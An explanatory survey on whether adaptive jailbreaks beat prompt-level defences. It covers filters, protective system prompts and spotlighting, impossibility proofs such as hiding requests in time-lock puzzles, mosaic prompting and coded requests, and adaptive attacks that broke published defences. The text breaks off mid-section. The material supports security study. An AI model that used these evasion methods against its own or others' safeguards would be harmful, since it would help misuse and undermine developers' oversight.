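# Can dynamic jailbreaks defeat frontier language models despite prompt-level security?

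## What counts as a dynamic jailbreak, and what counts as defeating a model

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, by which a user gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for working ransomware or help with a nerve agent. Users have looked for ways around these refusals since the first chatbots came out. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers in computer security), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the history from simple role-playing tricks that worked on GPT-3.5 to attacks in which one language model writes and rewrites prompts against another.

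Most of those later attacks are dynamic, meaning the attacker reads the model's response and changes the prompt accordingly. Meanwhile, developers have kept adding protections around their models, many of them aimed at the prompt. Some people confidently claim that the attacks defeat these protections and others just as confidently deny it, but they are often talking about different things.

### One request on its way through the system

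A commercial chatbot is a language model with a fair amount of other machinery around it. Suppose a user asks one for working ransomware.

The model never receives that request by itself. The developer, or a company that has built a product on the model (the deployer), places instructions called a system prompt before the user's messages. A system prompt can set a tone or a job, and it can also carry safety rules. Some deployers add software that rewrites the user's text or marks which parts of the input the model should trust. An input filter, a separate classifier that is usually a smaller AI model, scores the prompt and can block it before the main model answers. Anthropic runs checks of this kind on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and a request that triggers them may visibly pass to a less capable model.

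If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. If it answers, an output filter (another separate classifier) checks the answer and can block it. Even if the answer reaches the user, the developer can review the traffic later, look for accounts with a pattern of misuse, and restrict or ban them.

The big developers describe their own systems in roughly these terms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. It adds that accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk get a model that refuses more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes much the same stack, on the reasoning that each layer alone is imperfect but the combination is hard to get through. Another Anthropic post adds access controls, which limit who can use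 a model. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using layered pipelines to guard earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

Prompt-level security consists of the defences that act on the text going into a model: the protective system prompt, the rewriting or marking of input, and the input filter. Refusal training changes the model itself, output filters check its responses, and account monitoring tracks behaviour over days or weeks, so none of these is prompt-level. Some newer checks don't fit neatly into these categories, such as the classifiers OpenAI now runs on a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it works), but they aren't prompt-level either.

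A protective system prompt only protects when somebody other than the attacker writes it. Developers also sell direct access to their models through a programming interface (an API), where the customer often supplies the system prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore lists the system prompt among the places where an attack can go. Filters have a different problem, which is that they can block harmless requests as well as attacks. A filter that blocked every prompt would be impossible to beat but useless. Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these wrongly blocked requests, or false positives. It set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that an attack that gets slightly past them still produces only harmless output.

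### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is normally the victim. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a website, and the site's owner has hidden a line in the page instructing any AI model that reads it to recommend a particular brand of flour. If the summary recommends that flour, the injection has worked, even though the user did nothing wrong and the model gave nobody any forbidden help.

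*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which broke 12 published defences with attacks of both kinds, makes about the same distinction. It says a jailbreaker works against the intent of the model's designer, while an injector works against the intent of the user. Others use the words more loosely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls the flour case "indirect" injection and keeps "direct" injection for a user who tries to override the system prompt, as does OpenAI. PIAtlas, a catalogue of injection techniques from *SoK* (2026), defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism (outside text overriding trusted instructions), so a single attack can be both. By that definition, a user who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has performed an injection, though no third party was involved.

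Keeping the third-party sense is simpler, and it stops people from citing the wrong statistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that the defender succeeded against indirect injection 99.79% of the time, averaged per query. That rate is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model resists a determined user.

### Static and dynamic attacks

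A static attack uses a fixed prompt or template that does not change in response to the target. In a dynamic attack, which many papers call adaptive, the attacker revises the attack in light of the target's replies or defences. Suppose an AI maths tutor has been trained to give hints but never the final answer. A pupil who pastes in a sentence copied from a forum is using a static attack. Another pupil asks whether the answer is 40, learns that it is higher, tries 60, learns that it is lower, and keeps narrowing the range until they have the answer. This is a dynamic attack, although none of the pupil's messages looks like an attack on its own.

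Timm and colleagues have a sensible rule for borderline cases: a method is dynamic if it searches repeatedly against the target. If a language model rewrites a prompt once, without seeing how the target responds, the attack is static. A scripted follow-up question is also static, even though it adds a turn to the conversation. Nasr and colleagues have a slightly different emphasis, on an attacker who studies how a defence works and designs the attack around it. An attacker could do some of that before sending any messages. Both kinds of adaptation count as dynamic, and in practice they tend to occur together.

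Xu and colleagues write a jailbreak as a transformation T that turns a harmful request P into a disguised prompt T(P). The model answers with R, and a judge compares R with P, because T(P) may no longer look much like what the attacker wanted. A static attacker fixes T beforehand, while a dynamic attacker picks the next T after seeing the earlier answers. Nasr and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop that proposes candidate prompts, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the next batch. A person, an evolutionary search, or a language model rewarded when its prompts do better can run the loop.

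Most published attacks already use some feedback. Of the 34 methods that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 24 need repeated responses from the target. Static attacks become less effective over time because developers patch a prompt once it circulates widely. Dynamic attacks take more resources to run. Timm and colleagues left them out of their tests for that reason, though they acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stall.

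### What the attacker gets to see

How well the search goes depends on how much comes back from the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the answer. An attacker who lacks the weights but can see confidence scores, which give the probability of each possible next word, can tell how close a failed attempt came to working. Outsiders who attack a leading commercial model usually see only its text replies, because the developer keeps the weights to itself. They can still practise on an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, and then try the result on the commercial one. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

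An attacker has even less information when they learn only whether the system blocked the prompt, but those yes-or-no results can still guide later attempts. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported an automated attack that can work from block-or-pass signals alone. It concluded that defences that examine one interaction at a time will struggle against this attack, and recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic.

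The volume of traffic matters because some searches take a huge number of queries. According to figures in Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method, which needs the model's weights, takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of 20 tokens (word fragments). Nobody notices this on an attacker's own computer, but that many queries from a customer account would be conspicuous.

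### Counting successes

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate, or successes divided by attempts. It often goes wrong, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt.

Here is an invented example. A researcher takes five harmful requests and tries each one ten times.

| Request | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1 |
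| D | 10 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 0 |

The attack success rate per attempt is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The rate per request is 3 out of 5, or 60%, if a request counts as a success when any of its ten attempts succeeds. If all ten successful attempts had been on request A, the rate per attempt would still be 20%, but the rate per request would drop to 20%.

Published papers mostly count success per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure usually gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met, not the share of attacks that worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) define the rate as the number of requests with at least one success within K tries, divided by n, the total number of requests. Any statement of the result should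 therefore include K, but authors often leave it out. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the formula for ignoring effort below that limit, since a request that succeeds on the first try counts the same as one that succeeds on the last.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 tries give about 60%, and 392 tries give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. An earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but it used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and a single response for the rival.

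A dynamic attacker's tries aren't independent, of course, because each one builds on the last. The formula is better read as a baseline that a clever attack ought to beat. Some barely do. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no disguise whatever, to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They asked each one fifty times with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests got through at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. (They also complain that many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, which flatters everybody's numbers.)

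An attack's measured success rate also depends on how researchers define success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded the answers in several ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 144 of 150 cases if success meant that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. When a language model graded the answers for specific and convincing content, successes fell to 4 of 150. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed had merely translated the request back into English. Because these models are old or small, the rates can't be applied to frontier models, but a grader that checks only for refusal phrases would count such translations as jailbreaks on any model.

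### Four readings of the claim

"Attackers can still jailbreak frontier models" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

1. Some harmful request gets through.
2. A request that the attacker chose gets through.
3. A universal jailbreak exists for a high-risk domain: one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in, say, biological weapons or hacking.
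4. An attacker can keep using the jailbreak without the developer detecting it and banning the account.

The first reading is the easiest to establish, because it takes one genuine example and no success rate. It is also little disputed. Anthropic says in its Fable 5 post that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Developers do dispute how much a given example matters. Anthropic put the jailbreaks reported around the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 in its mildest category, meaning they reached only behaviour the filters had blocked as a precaution.

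Getting a chosen request through is harder, because the attacker can't try a hundred requests and keep whichever one works. To test it, a researcher has to fix the requests beforehand and report the success rate for each one, along with the number of tries. This is probably closest to what most people imagine a jailbreak to be, where someone wants a particular thing from the model and gets it.

Universal jailbreaks worry security people most. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of a UK AISI team, compares one to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic remark. Serious misuse usually takes many exchanges with a model, and an attacker who must find a new trick for each step may well give up. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. FAR.AI's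 announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls such a method a reusable key, but a method that meets the 75% standard may still fail on nearly a quarter of the requests in that domain, possibly including the one the attacker cares about. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats breadth as a matter of degree, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for it.

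Staying undetected is a separate problem from getting an answer. An attacker who needs several thousand blocked prompts to find a universal jailbreak might lose the account before using it, while a narrower jailbreak might never be noticed. Developers do look for misuse. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter report on the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic keeps business customers' data from models of that class for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity. Defeat in this sense is also the hardest for researchers to test. Researchers who attack a model with the developer's permission don't risk a ban, so their success doesn't show whether a real attacker would go undetected.

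### With the protections switched on

The claim that dynamic jailbreaks work regardless of prompt-level security adds a condition to all four readings. To support the claim, a test has to have the prompt-level measures running. Much of the published evidence doesn't meet this condition. Experiments on open-weight models involve no filter unless the researchers add one. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests with dynamic attackers, which probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy over several turns. The scoring is strict, because an attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. But OpenAI ran those tests on the model without its production safeguards, and says that the classifiers it adds in production make a jailbreak much harder.

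Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked the hosted products of four companies through their ordinary APIs, with whatever protections each company had in place, but used only static attacks. OpenAI's test used dynamic attackers but left out the filters. Neither test is enough to establish the title claim, which requires dynamic attacks on models with their defences in place.

Even when all of a commercial system's defences are running, an outside tester often can't tell what stopped an attack. The input filter may have caught it, the model may have refused, or an output filter may have cut off the answer. To measure how much the prompt-level defences contribute, researchers have to run the same attacks with those defences on and then off, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They can do that in a laboratory with a defence they built themselves, but on a commercial model they need the developer's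 cooperation.

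## What theory says about the limits of protective prompts and filters

Experiments can only test defences that somebody has already built. Several researchers have tried to go further by proving mathematically that no protective prompt, or no filter of a certain kind, could stop every attack. But proving that a jailbreak exists does not show how to find it, and each proof rests on assumptions that a real chatbot may not satisfy.

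### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model and its protective system prompt, with no filter around them. They treat a language model as a blend of two text generators, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are its bad and good components, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. This split is fairly plausible because a model learns from text by many kinds of people, and one can sort those sources into two groups.

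A prompt changes the weights on the good and bad components according to Bayes' rule. If the bad component would be likely to produce the prompt and the good one wouldn't, the prompt is evidence for the bad component, and the model's next words become more like that component's output.

The theorem requires α to be above zero, so it doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely. The two components must also stay distinguishable. When the bad component generates text, the log-likelihood ratio of each new sentence must favour it over the good one by at least β on average. Finally, the bad component must keep behaving badly no matter what text came before. This is a strong assumption, since a real model's bad component might well behave better if the prompt asked it to.

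Given all this, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component, and the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. The logarithm is worrying because a developer who makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9/β to the number of sentences an attacker needs.

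### A worked example

Suppose the unwanted behaviour has a prior weight of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt multiplies those odds by e (about 2.72).

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on the bad behaviour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 7 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 12 | 163 | 99.4% |

If the bad behaviour has a starting probability of one in a thousand and each sentence multiplies its odds by e, seven sentences make it more likely than not, because the natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9. With a starting probability of one in a million, the attacker would need fourteen sentences.

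If the developer first writes a protective prompt of four sentences, and each one divides the odds by e, the attacker needs eleven sentences instead of seven, because four go to undoing the prompt. If each protective sentence carries one and a half times the weight of an attacking one, the attacker needs thirteen. A longer protective prompt helps more, but the attacker can always offset it by writing more.

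The theorem is more complicated than this simple version. A sentence shifts the odds by β or more on average, so a particular sentence may shift them much less. The sentences must also be ones the bad component would plausibly write. The theorem's target is also stricter than "more likely than not". With the same prior, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives eleven sentences, compared with seven in the simple version.

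A protective prompt of length |s₀| then adds this to the guaranteed length:

(β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

β′ is an upper limit on how far a sentence separates the two components, σ measures how much sentences vary, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Wolf and colleagues estimated β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35 for one behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat, a small open model. With those values and δ at 0.1, a four-sentence protective prompt adds about nine sentences.

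They also tested the method by training a copy of the model to be disagreeable and feeding its text to the original. The original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Their rough estimates of α for such behaviours are tiny, from one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion, but a single sentence can shift the odds so far that a few are enough to bring the behaviour out.

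A long conversation is harder for the attacker than a single prompt, because each refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next and works like another protective prompt. Generating many answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one also helps, but the length of the attack needed again grows only logarithmically, here with the number of answers. In the example, if the system chooses the best of a hundred answers, the attacker needs about five more sentences.

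None of this directly threatens a commercial chatbot. Wolf and colleagues build their prompt by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model, and their stand-in required the model's weights. The behaviours they tested were attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration, and making a model rude is much easier than getting it to produce working ransomware. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas useful help with a crime usually takes pages. Their setup also has no filter, and an input filter ought to catch a prompt made of text that a badly behaved model would write.

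However, the formula is an upper limit, so shorter or less conspicuous prompts may work.

### Filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that look for fixed patterns, such as a list of slurs, from filters that block text because of what it means. Their impossibility claim applies to the second kind, which includes most filters on commercial chatbots.

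Part of the argument comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Malicious behavior is one example. Since users give chatbots programs, and instructions that amount to programs, no filter can correctly decide in every case whether they are harmful.

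Undecidability limits filters less than the term suggests. Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't technically apply to real computers or to prompts of limited length. It also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter that blocks whatever it can't verify never lets a malicious program through, but it also blocks many harmless ones. People still find antivirus software useful, although the same theorem applies to it.

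Their next argument, which concerns output filters, does hold for text of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and the user can decode the result. For any harmless-looking answer, some code turns a harmful answer into it. A filter that examines only the answer can't rule out that it is a harmful one in code, so if the filter must block harmful text in every possible code, it has to block everything or nothing. The argument doesn't extend to input filters, which may be able to spot the instruction to use a code, or to filters that can examine the prompt and the answer together.

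The most practical part of the paper is an attack that Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting, in which a user asks for permitted pieces separately and combines them into something prohibited. For example, if a school chatbot refuses to write essays but will help with parts of one, a pupil can ask for the outline, each paragraph and the conclusion in separate conversations and end up with an essay. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about ransomware, much of which consists of functions with ordinary uses. A filter that examines one conversation at a time would miss the attack because each request is allowed on its own.

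In their extreme example, a system can give only two different answers, but a user could still assign 0 to one and 1 to the other and have the model spell out a forbidden text bit by bit. In 2023 they thought GPT-4 would struggle to do this reliably, and an input filter could still block the instructions that set up the encoding.

How much an attacker learns from a mosaic prompt, which splits a forbidden request into harmless ones, depends on what they already know. Someone who gets a model to output a forbidden text by asking for its letters in order learns nothing, because they needed the text to know which letters to ask for. With software, the parts may be laborious to write but easy to assemble. In other fields, knowing which parts to ask for could be most of the expertise, in which case harmless answers don't help a novice much. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the risk has to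 be judged case by case.

Some defenses can still work. A developer could permit only prompts and answers from an approved list and check every combination, though the result would be closer to a lookup table than a chatbot. More usefully, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring can connect the pieces of a mosaic that a filter examines separately, at least when they all come from one account.

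### A filter weaker than its model

An input filter runs on every message, so developers keep it much smaller and faster than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this gap into a theorem. It has four premises:

- Some prompts make the model produce harmful answers.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals.
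- Harmless users send a wide variety of prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

From these they prove that there are models for which no such filter can distinguish a certain class of harmful prompts from harmless ones.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. Take n = 77, start with 2, and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this. They multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, note that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a huge number of squarings, the person who made the puzzle still has the shortcut, while everyone else has to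 do the squarings one after another. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. (That nobody will find a faster way is an assumption, but a standard one in cryptography.)

An attacker could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter could respond by blocking anything that looks like a long random number. Ball and colleagues get around this by hiding the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. When a language model writes text, it uses random numbers to choose among likely words. They replace those numbers with the puzzle, which looks just as random to anyone without the time to solve it. The result is a normal-looking prompt, perhaps a request for a poem. The target model works backwards from the wording to recover the puzzle, solves it, and answers the hidden request.

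Ordinary chatbots don't do this. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does, and they admit that its behaviour may look contrived. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain this limit in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT class that Gluch taught. The proof wraps an honest model in a new, malicious one, so it doesn't establish that any given model on the market is open to a jailbreak.

The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong. The theorem matters most to someone such as a regulator, who might want one filter that works on every company's model without access to any model's internals. A single counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter. The counterexample matters much less to a company that trained its own model and guards it with its own filter.

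Still, the weakness behind the theorem does appear in practice. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the final version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts past two small open filters. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. Rewriting the prompts in simple codes raised those figures to 88% and 92% with the best code tested on each filter. A prompt that passes the filter succeeds only if the model then decodes the request and complies with it. The codes were fixed in advance, so this was a static attack.

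A separate team led by Fairoze had already used coded requests to jailbreak commercial models, including Gemini and Grok. Quanta Magazine attributes that success to filters too weak to decode the requests, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of the models' safety training. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

Ball and colleagues prove that a filter much weaker than the model it guards will fail for at least one possible model. This doesn't establish their conclusion that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, because the theorem doesn't show that every real model needs a guard of its own size. It also doesn't cover defences with access to the model's internals, such as the classifiers OpenAI runs on activations.

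A companion theorem about output filters holds even for filters more powerful than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm takes longer to work out than the filter has available, such as a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a nerve agent seem easy to recognise as harmful.

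### Gödel's theorem and adversarial prompts

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the much broader claim that any finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the journal version in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that a fixed set of guardrails can't be universally robust.

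The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. Some texts have no short program, but Chaitin showed that a fixed proof-checker can't confirm this for any particular text once the length that counts as short is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one that some text has no short program, and then print that text, contradicting the proof.

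Vassilev applies Chaitin's theorem to the set of prompts a policy forbids, and correctly finds that there are truths about those prompts that no checker can verify. But it doesn't follow, as he concludes, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unverifiable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, no prompt can evade a filter that blocks everything, even though Chaitin's theorem applies to that filter too.

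Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, which has the same gap. His informal argument is better. He argues that human language is so flexible that people can hide a harmful intention in endless ways, and a finite list of rules won't anticipate them all. This is plausible, but it's an observation about language that relies little on Gödel's work.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is another attempt to extend the older results. It uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to try to close the gap that Glukhov and colleagues left open, which is that real computers are finite. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. The paper is about certifying an entire AI system as safe, including one that modifies itself, so it applies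 only indirectly to prompt filters. Also, the lack of one method that decides all finite cases doesn't make any single case undecidable. One could in principle check a particular filter against every prompt that fits in a particular model's input, though there are far too many prompts to do this in practice.

### Costly attacks and impossible ones

The best reply to these results is that security does not require attacks to be impossible. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes a burglar with good tools would need to open them. Most cryptography also relies on attacks taking too long, and so does Ball and colleagues' own proof, because the filter could solve the time-lock puzzle with enough time. A defence is therefore good enough if a jailbreak takes more effort to find than it is worth to the attacker.

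Vassilev agrees. He points out that his proof does not show attackers how to build an exploit, and he told NIST that defenders should aim to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends constant red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Only Wolf and colleagues quantify the attacker's effort. They find that the prompt needed to elicit a bad behaviour grows slowly as that behaviour gets rarer, which is not reassuring. But they count only the sentences in the finished prompt. Most of a dynamic attacker's effort goes into finding that prompt, and researchers have to measure that effort.

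Wolf and colleagues also assume that the developer fixes the protective prompt before the attacker responds. In practice, the developer can then retrain a filter or ban an account, and the attacker may have to start again. But under Ball and colleagues' theorem, updating a sufficiently weak filter wouldn't help, because the same hidden prompts get past every such filter, including ones nobody has built yet. Again, this applies only to a model that someone has built to unlock those prompts.

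## Laboratory tests of protective prompts and input filters

According to Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a protective prompt can delay an attacker but never stop one. In the first laboratory tests, though, adding a sentence or two of text stopped most of the known jailbreaks with almost no downside. These defences did worse when researchers tried attacks that adapt to them.

### The early results

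In 2023, users shared jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT on a website called Jailbreak Chat. Most of the prompts asked the model to play a character who had no rules. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple defense that added one sentence before the user's message and another after it, both telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful content.

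The test combined 58 prompts from the website with ten harmful requests, such as writing fake news or malicious software, to make 580 attacks. The reminder cut the share of attacks that worked from 67% to 19% on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and from 20% to 5% on GPT-4. The reminder apparently depends on a model having some refusal training, because it helped less on Vicuna, an open model whose makers had put little effort into that training. Vicuna's rate fell only from 87% to 70%.

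Xie and colleagues also simulated attackers who know about the reminder by writing two wrappers that told ChatGPT to disregard any instructions outside them. The reminder mostly withstood both, but the wrappers were not revised after they failed, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt. A multi-step attack that got ChatGPT to reveal email addresses was much more successful. On a sample of 100 addresses from one company, it worked 93% of the time without the reminder and 80% with it.

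Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, replaced the handwritten reminder with one that a computer finds by trial and error. Robust Prompt Optimization, or RPO, produces a string of 20 tokens that the deployer attaches after the user's message. The program looks for the string s that minimises

−log P(refusal | A(x + s))

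where x is a harmful request and A is whichever jailbreak, out of a small collection, works best against the current string. The quantity is small when the model is very likely to refuse.

The program starts with 25 harmful requests. It applies three kinds of jailbreak to each and keeps the one that makes a harmful answer most likely. Then it uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would make a refusal more likely, tries a batch of 64, and keeps the best. It runs 500 rounds of swaps and chooses the jailbreak again every 50 rounds. The program runs on Llama 2 7B, but the deployer can paste the finished string into another model's system prompt.

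On JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests, RPO cut the success rate of an attack called PAIR against GPT-4, then a frontier model, from 50% to 6%. PAIR is a dynamic attack, in which one language model rewrites its prompt in response to the target's replies. But Zhou and colleagues used the jailbreak prompts that came with the benchmark, which suggests that PAIR had written them earlier, without RPO in place, and that the GPT-4 test was therefore static. When they reran PAIR against RPO on two open models, its success rate rose only from 16% to 20% on Vicuna and stayed at zero on Llama 2.

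RPO also helped GPT-4 less on HarmBench, a larger and more varied set of requests, where it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 34% to 31% and the average over six attacks from 19% to 16%. RPO was not the best defence against every attack. Handwritten jailbreaks still worked on Vicuna 70% of the time with RPO, but only 15% of the time if another model first rephrased the user's message. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a comparison of 19 attacks and nine defences in which no defence was best overall. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that RPO usually doesn't make a model fully robust, and under their mathematical analysis the protection can weaken against attackers stronger than the ones in the search.

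### Marking the text and repeating the task

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are meant to defend against prompt injection, where the deployer at least knows which text to distrust. With both methods, the deployer tries to pass that knowledge on to the model.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions of spotlighting. Delimiting puts a symbol at each end of the untrusted text, and the system prompt instructs the model not to obey anything in between. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, which marks the text as untrusted throughout. Encoding converts the whole text into a code that a capable model can read but is unlikely to confuse with the developer's instructions.

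Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to drop the task and reply with a particular word. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. These results are impressive, but all the documents contained variations on the same simple attack. Hines and colleagues recommended against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them, and suggested that deployers pick new marking symbols at random for every request.

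They also said they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that in its tests, spotlighting worked mainly because the extra symbols broke up the injected words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. If so, spotlighting works more by disrupting particular wordings than by helping the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and an attacker can search for wordings that still work.

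Prompt sandwiching is a simple defense that places untrusted text between two statements of the task. In an example from Schulhoff's *Sandwich Defense* (2024), the system prompt asks for a translation into French, the untrusted text follows, and a final line reminds the model to translate the text above. Putting the reminder last is meant to keep the model on its original task. The article also mentions one known way around this defense.

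### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each of 12 published defences. Most of the papers presenting these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Seven of the 12 defenses are clearly prompt-level. Three are the protective prompts just described (RPO, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching), and four are filters (Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor). Of the remaining five, three train the model and two set a trap for injected text.

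All the attacks follow the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, but they run it in very different ways. The gradient attack, which the team used only on RPO, uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens to swap. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 separate sessions per request, and the researchers then adjust its weights to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more common. This attacking model had no safety training, and the researchers gave it the methods section of the paper on the defence it was attacking.

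The search attack refines its prompts over successive generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on earlier attempts, a second model rates from 1 to 10 how close each one came to succeeding, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best for the next generation. The attack can query the target up to 800 times.

Over 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They watched the target model's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, then revised the text and resubmitted it. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants when a defence was running.

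RPO did very badly. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests and the gradient attack on 96%.

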